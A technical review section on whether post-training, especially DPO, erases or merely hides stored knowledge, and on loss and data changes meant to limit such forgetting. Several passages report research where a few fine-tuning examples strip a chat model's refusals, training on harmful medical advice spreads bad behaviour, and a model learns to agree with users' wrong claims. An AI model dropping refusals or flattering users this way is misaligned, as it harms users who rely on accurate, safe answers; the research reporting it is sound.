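Post-training can make a model's answers better or worse while probes can still read the underlying information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six pretrained models with their post-trained versions. In every model, probes could tell almost perfectly whether negated statements were true, yet several pretrained models answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. On the task of judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made answers less accurate on average, although probes still separated the two kinds of text well.

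In the two models for which Laubrock had a checkpoint after every stage, the authorship answers changed during SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found the same timing in OLMo 2 7B when it tested recall of information given earlier in the prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after SFT, and then only to 49 after DPO. Neither study tested recall of stored facts, but both suggest that SFT changes how a model uses information much more than DPO does.

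### Bringing forgotten facts back

Recovery experiments give the clearest evidence that a model can appear to forget facts it still holds. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

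To see what knowledge remained, the researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. The two halves shared no facts, so a model that had lost someone's birthday couldn't relearn it this way. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 per cent for copies taken during the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96 per cent for a copy taken at the end. Nearly all the apparent loss was therefore reversible, although the retraining was substantial, using half of a very large question set.

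It took much less training to restore refusals. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that taught it to obey every request cut its safety score from 100 per cent to zero. Training it on refusals of ten harmful requests then raised the score to about 99 per cent.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can disappear and return. When many new facts have similar kinds of answers, early training pushes the model's internal representations in one shared direction, which favours those answers on every question. Training also makes slower changes that damage individual facts. To take an invented example, a model that has learned facts about car makers is asked for the capital of Burkina Faso and gives the answer with the highest logit.

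| Answer | Before | Shared shift only | Shift and lasting damage | Damage, with the shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouagadougou | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Accra | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Toyota | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The shared shift makes the model answer "Toyota", and removing the shift restores the correct answer, "Ouagadougou". If the model's knowledge of the fact is damaged, removing the shift only replaces one wrong answer with another.

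Palit and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning erases knowledge or only stops the model from stating it, using facts that OLMo 2 1B could recall beforehand. Recall of these facts dropped when the model learned new facts about invented people, then recovered as training on the same facts continued. When the model learned the makers of real products, recall kept falling. In both cases, removing the main direction of change from each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

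These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning. DPO may not produce the same shift, because much of what the two answers in a pair have in common cancels out.

Earlier work found that style changes faster than knowledge. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on specialist text and tested them on passages that varied the topic, style or facts separately. Preferences for topic and style changed quickly, needed little of the model's capacity, and showed mainly at the start of a text. Factual learning was slow and accounted for only a small part of the change in probabilities. These results concern how fast models learn new facts and don't directly measure how fast they lose old ones.

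Post-training can also make a model state facts it previously got wrong. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that corrected answers to questions left out of training. Some of the correct answers had appeared in only 9 to 16 of 128 samples before training, and about 52 per cent of these became the model's top answer afterwards. The model's first answer before training was therefore a poor guide to what it had stored.

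### Evidence of real loss

Long training does seem to erase some facts. Palit and colleagues still found a slow decline after they removed the shared shift. The fall from nearly 100 to 96 per cent in the recovery test by Zheng and colleagues may be the same process.

A sudden drop in recall is weaker evidence of erasure. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new people caused recall of old facts to collapse within a few hundred steps, and interprets this as erasure. A simplified model without attention layers behaved the same way, which suggests that the layers that store associations changed. But the shared shift that Palit and colleagues describe can cause an equally sudden collapse in the same kind of layer without erasing the facts.

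Knowledge loss is harder to avoid when a model has little spare capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. Models already close to their capacity limit couldn't learn more without overwriting what they had learned.

Evidence from repeated training stages is mixed. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) argues that when SFT and DPO alternate, each stage undoes part of the other. The resulting loss of performance may or may not be permanent. When Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on eight tasks in a row, accuracy on earlier tasks sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during training on later ones.

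Average scores can also hide losses, since a model that forgets 20 facts and starts stating 18 others appears to have lost only two. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question and corrected for lucky guesses. Turning pretrained models into chat models caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in culture and general knowledge. Harmon and colleagues point out that some of the forgotten facts may still be in the model.

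Rarely seen facts are the hardest to classify as lost or merely unstated. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but recall of the rare facts was often more than 25 points lower. A model can therefore easily lose access to rare facts. They may also be easier to erase, but failing to retrieve one is poor evidence of erasure, since many were already hard to retrieve.

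### Short DPO runs and the missing test

For short DPO runs, the evidence suggests that most of the knowledge is still there. DPO left intact the parts of the model that produce toxic text, facts sit in nearly the same places after full post-training, and most early forgetting in the recovery experiments was reversible. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama 3 got worse at short questions after DPO on biographies, but better when the training data also included trivia pairs. This fits too, but because the model trained on both kinds of pair together, the trivia may have prevented a loss instead of reversing one.

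None of these experiments tried to recover facts that a model had stopped stating after DPO. Researchers could ask a model each question many times before and after training, then select the facts that it used to state reliably but no longer does. They could then try to recover these facts by rewording the questions, using a probe and briefly retraining the model on unrelated facts. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a suitable probe, trained on 2,000 questions that share no facts with the test. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) adds a learned prefix to every prompt to look for facts that researchers have deliberately overwritten, and the same method could work here.

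The test would also need a control group of facts that the model never knew. Suppose retraining restores 80 of 100 lost facts but produces correct answers for only 10 of 100 control facts. Most of the lost facts must then have survived DPO. If it produces 10 correct answers in each group, guessing could explain them all. Huang and colleagues' ten-pass DPO run would suit this test because accuracy fell gradually during training. Testing recovery after each pass would show whether recoverable facts become harder to restore as training continues.

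## Which changes to the data or the loss reduce these failures?

Several changes to the DPO loss stop chosen answers from becoming much less likely or keep the policy closer to the reference model. Their developers have mostly tested them by win rate, instruction following or ranking accuracy, so we have little evidence on whether they protect answers to unrelated factual questions. Developers can also change the data by adding machine-labelled preference pairs from the target domain, fresh answers from the policy or pairs about single facts, as earlier sections describe.

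### Keeping the chosen answer likely

The simplest remedy adds an SFT term for the chosen answer, much as CPO does:

```
DPO loss  −  α log π(y_w | x)
```

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that α, the weight on the added term, is hard to set. When β is 0.1, the DPO part of the loss raises the likelihood of the chosen answer with a strength of 0.05 at the first update, and this strength shrinks as the margin grows. The added term always has strength α. At the common setting of α = 1, it starts out 20 times as strong as the DPO part, so training becomes mostly imitation and can pull the model far from the reference. If α is much smaller, the chosen answer can still become less likely.

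DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer falls below its probability under the reference model:

```
−log σ( β s(y_w) − β s(y_l) − λ × max(0, −β s(y_w)) )
```

In the earlier pair, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected answer's by 13. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss improved from 0.693 to 0.371. With λ at 5, DPO-Positive subtracts a penalty of 5 × 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 from the margin of 0.8, which leaves −1.7 and raises the loss to 1.868. However, if the rejected answer's log-probability had fallen by more than 30, the drop would have outweighed the penalty and the DPO-Positive loss would have improved too.

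Bounded-DPO, Cho and colleagues' method, limits how much making the rejected answer less likely can reduce the loss. It replaces that answer's probability under the policy with a weighted average of its probabilities under the policy and the reference model. With equal weights, this average can't fall below half the reference probability, so a pair's loss can drop below its starting value only if the chosen answer keeps at least half its original probability. This guarantee covers only training on a single pair, because with many pairs the average loss can fall while some chosen answers lose more than half of their probability.

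The table shows how two updates change each loss, with α at 1, λ at 5 and equal weights in the mixture. A minus sign means the loss improves.

| Loss | Chosen +1, rejected −2 | Chosen −5, rejected −13 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.14 | −0.32 |
| DPO with the SFT term | −1.14 | +4.68 |
| DPO-Positive | −0.14 | +1.17 |
| Bounded-DPO | −0.08 | +0.24 |

Cho and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 25.25 with DPO, 25.95 with DPO plus the SFT term, 26.46 with DPO-Positive and 27.15 with Bounded-DPO. At 7 billion parameters, the scores were 72.73, 73.53, 72.46 and 74.28, so DPO-Positive no longer beat DPO. They ran each version once, and some of these gaps are small enough to be chance. They didn't test factual questions.

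*DPO-Shift* (2025) analyses another loss that pushes down the probability of rejected answers less strongly than DPO does. It finds that one training step with this loss usually leaves the chosen answer more likely than a DPO step would, but also tends to rank fewer pairs correctly. One way to limit this problem is to weaken the push mainly on pairs in which both answers are good. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* describes MaPPO, which uses reward scores to adjust the strength of the push. In its example, the chosen answer scores 0.95 out of 1 and the rejected one 0.91, so there is little reason to make the rejected answer much less likely. MaPPO improved results on three chat benchmarks, but it needs a source of reward scores.

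### Stronger penalties for moving away

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward. Suppose a policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand attempts. The KL divergence is then the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9. If the reference model gives the answer once in a million attempts, the divergence only doubles to 13.8, although the data contain far less evidence about that answer.

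The chi-squared penalty uses the average probability ratio itself, which is 1,000 in the first case and a million in the second. Huang and colleagues combine it with the KL penalty in a method called χPO. This requires one main change to DPO, replacing s(y) with s(y) + e^s(y):

```
−log σ( β [ s(y_w) + e^s(y_w) ]  −  β [ s(y_l) + e^s(y_l) ] )
```

The full method also clips extreme margins. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer about 22,000 times as likely as before. Under the combined penalty, the limit is about 11 times, ignoring constants.

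An example adapted from the paper shows why this helps. There are four possible answers, and the data happen to contain no comparisons involving B or C. The data therefore don't show which of them is good, and the learned reward scores them wrongly. Both methods use that reward with β set to 0.1.

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
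| B | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO puts almost all its probability on C, while χPO mostly gives A, which the data do cover. Increasing β to 0.5 would also raise DPO's average reward to about 0.33. However, Huang and colleagues prove that in a harder version of the example, no value of β lets DPO improve with more data as quickly as χPO does. They also prove that adding an SFT term to DPO doesn't solve this problem in general.

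χPO's main guarantee is that, with enough pairs, it does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well. This includes the reference model, so training shouldn't make the model much worse. DPO needs the much wider coverage described earlier. But χPO's guarantee assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the training prompts, so it doesn't apply to a new task.

Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and found that χPO mainly helped in settings where DPO did badly, with more passes through the data or a smaller β. With β at 0.05, χPO had a win rate of 56.5 per cent after one pass, against 55.8 for DPO. After four passes, χPO had 48.0 per cent and DPO had 38.0. With β at 0.005, DPO's win rate after four passes was only 0.5 per cent, while χPO's was 51.6.

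The chi-squared penalty does less to stop both answers from becoming less likely. For the pair whose answers fell by 5 and 13, the terms e^s(y) are almost zero, so the χPO loss is about 0.37, the same as DPO's. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) introduces a loss called SquaredPO to address this. It replaces s(y) with s(y) × e^(−s(y)), which makes falls in probability count for much more. With β at 0.1, the rejected answer's log-probability must fall by 10 to add one point of margin under DPO, but only by about 1.7 under SquaredPO, so SquaredPO's updates weaken much sooner.

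They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries and measured win rates against the same model before training, in per cent.

| Passes | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO avoided the drops in performance seen with DPO, but it barely improved on the starting model. It also largely stopped chosen answers from becoming less likely with every training pass. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6 per cent kept falling in likelihood in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO.

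Pipano and colleagues also tested the summary-trained models on general chat, a different task. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 29.6 per cent for DPO, 29.3 for χPO and 29.2 for SquaredPO, and the MT-Bench scores were also nearly equal. The stronger penalties therefore did no harm on the new task. However, the models had been trained for only one pass over the data, before DPO started to fail on summaries, so the results don't show whether the penalties prevent harm on chat when training goes on too long.

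### Training for the worst plausible shift

Distributionally robust training replaces the average loss on the training data with the worst average loss over a set of similar datasets. The developer decides how different those datasets may be. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, apply this idea to DPO at three levels:

- The group level allows for a different mix of data. If the model does badly on one group of examples, training gives that group more weight, up to a limit.
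- The prompt level allows for different wording. Training makes small changes to the numbers that represent each prompt, choosing the changes that raise the loss most.
- The preference level allows for a fraction ρ of the labels to be wrong or to reflect different tastes.

The preference level has a simple formula. Flipping a pair's label adds the margin m to its loss, so the worst case is

```
DPO loss  +  ρ × max(0, m)
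```

The standard DPO loss keeps falling as the margin m widens, but this loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ). With ρ at 0.05, training stops widening the margin at 2.94, where the predicted chance of the correct label is 95 per cent. With ρ at 0.01, it stops at 4.60.

Jian and Yang built preference pairs from short texts labelled by emotion. They changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, or changed the rule for deciding which answer was better. The table gives the percentage ranking accuracy of Qwen2.5 0.5B, averaged over all pairs and for the worst group.

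| Shift | DPO, average | TPO, average | DPO, worst group | TPO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.87 | 86.95 | 77.78 | 85.12 |
| Groups | 81.80 | 84.61 | 76.15 | 81.65 |
| Prompts | 83.17 | 85.47 | 76.98 | 82.56 |
| Preferences | 82.93 | 85.44 | 78.16 | 82.34 |
| All three | 82.60 | 85.25 | 76.40 | 79.94 |

Under the shifts, TPO improved average accuracy by two to three points and worst-group accuracy by four to six. With the prompt level alone, average accuracy reached 84.37 per cent when all three shifts were present, so that level could provide about two thirds of the gain. The benefit of robust training also depends on the model. On Llama 3.2 1B, two earlier robust versions of DPO had lower average accuracy than ordinary DPO under every shift.

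These shifts are much milder than moving from biographies to one-word answers, since swapping a few words in a prompt for synonyms doesn't change the task. TPO also keeps the stored answers fixed, so it doesn't cover response shift. This test measured only ranking.

Jian and Yang ran one broader test, training three Llama models on general preference data and scoring them on six benchmarks. The best TPO setting beat DPO on IFEval by 2 to 4 points. On MMLU-Pro, the closest of the six to a test of general knowledge, no TPO setting differed from DPO by more than half a point. They didn't report scores from before training, so it is unclear whether DPO had caused any drop in performance for TPO to prevent. TPO also trains more slowly than DPO, because each step begins with a search for the most harmful changes to the prompts.

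### Averaging the weights before and after training

After preference training, a developer can recover some lost abilities by averaging each of the model's weights with its value before that training. If a weight was 0.30 before and 0.50 afterwards, a mixture of 40 per cent old and 60 per cent new gives 0.42. The averaged model is still a single model and takes no more compute to run.

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared weight averaging with other ways to reduce forgetting, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. The experiments mainly used a 3-billion-parameter model trained on its own best-scoring answers. As the model's reward rose, its reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Every method that preserved these abilities also reduced the reward, but averaging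 gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

Lin and colleagues tried mixing in pretraining text, up to four times as much as there was preference data, but averaging still did better on two of three benchmarks. They suggest that the replayed text was too small a sample, about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. Many developers also can't replay the original data because the company that trained the model never released it.

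Averaging only the layers nearest the input sometimes improved both the reward and the other abilities. Lin and colleagues think this is because different tasks share basic features, such as good representations of words. They therefore divided the model into three blocks of layers and searched for the mixture in each block that gave the highest reward, keeping the overall mixture fixed. They applied this method to two public models trained with DPO.

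| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| The same, averaged | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| The same, averaged | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All the scores improved, so averaging did no visible harm here. But neither the reading tests, which supply a passage containing the answer, nor the translation tests measure stored facts. The common-sense score includes school science questions, which are closer to a factual test, and it rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 points.

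Developers still use model averaging. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes adapting models to Wolof, a West African language, and then running DPO on 233,804 preference pairs, none of them in Wolof. The developers then averaged the original model, the SFT version and the DPO version equally to reduce the risk of forgetting. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) extends averaging to repeated rounds of DPO, because a model that keeps training towards one goal can become too specialised.

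### A few hundred examples of good behaviour

Developers who can't replay old data may still have a few hundred examples of how the model should behave. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of using such examples during fine-tuning.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained to give harmful medical advice, which is known to make models behave badly on other subjects too. The goal was to confine the change to medicine, with the harmful advice standing in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere. Mixing about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers into the training data made behaviour on other subjects slightly worse. Giving these examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task.

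Two methods gave the best trade-offs. One added a KL penalty that kept the model's predictions on the 300 examples close to the original model's. The other ran DPO alongside the medical training, with good answers as chosen and bad answers as rejected. The KL penalty may work better than mixing the examples into the training data because it preserves the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while an ordinary training example gives only one correct token at each position.

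The other experiment more closely resembles the loss of factual accuracy. Azarbal and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at mathematics but also began to agree with wrong claims about capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly, so it could still give the right answer but didn't correct the user.

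They then added examples in which the model corrected users about capital cities. A KL penalty on these examples again did well, and so did removing the part of each update that would affect them. The results varied a lot between the six runs of each method, and the examples protected mainly subjects close to their own. To stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors, the researchers needed examples about common divisors. A developer would therefore have to guess which subjects are at risk. Both experiments used SFT for the main task, so they don't show how well the penalty works when DPO causes the problem.

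### Which remedies protect factual answers?

The capped margin from *The Alignment Paradox*, described earlier, has the clearest results of any altered DPO loss on short factual questions, but it helped only when training ran unusually long.

TPO's preference level also stops margins from growing without limit, so it might give similar protection, but Jian and Yang didn't test it on such questions. Bounded-DPO, χPO and SquaredPO limit other kinds of movement. The evidence for them comes from instruction following, mathematics, summaries and general chat, and a model can improve on all of these while forgetting facts.

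Weight averaging has the best evidence of preserving a range of abilities after DPO and takes almost no extra compute, though its gains on questions that need stored knowledge were tiny. The KL penalty on good examples addresses a different problem, in which the model can produce the right answer but agrees with a wrong one. None of these experiments tested the kind of decline Llama 3 showed on false-premise questions after training on biographies. Adding single-fact pairs reduced that decline.
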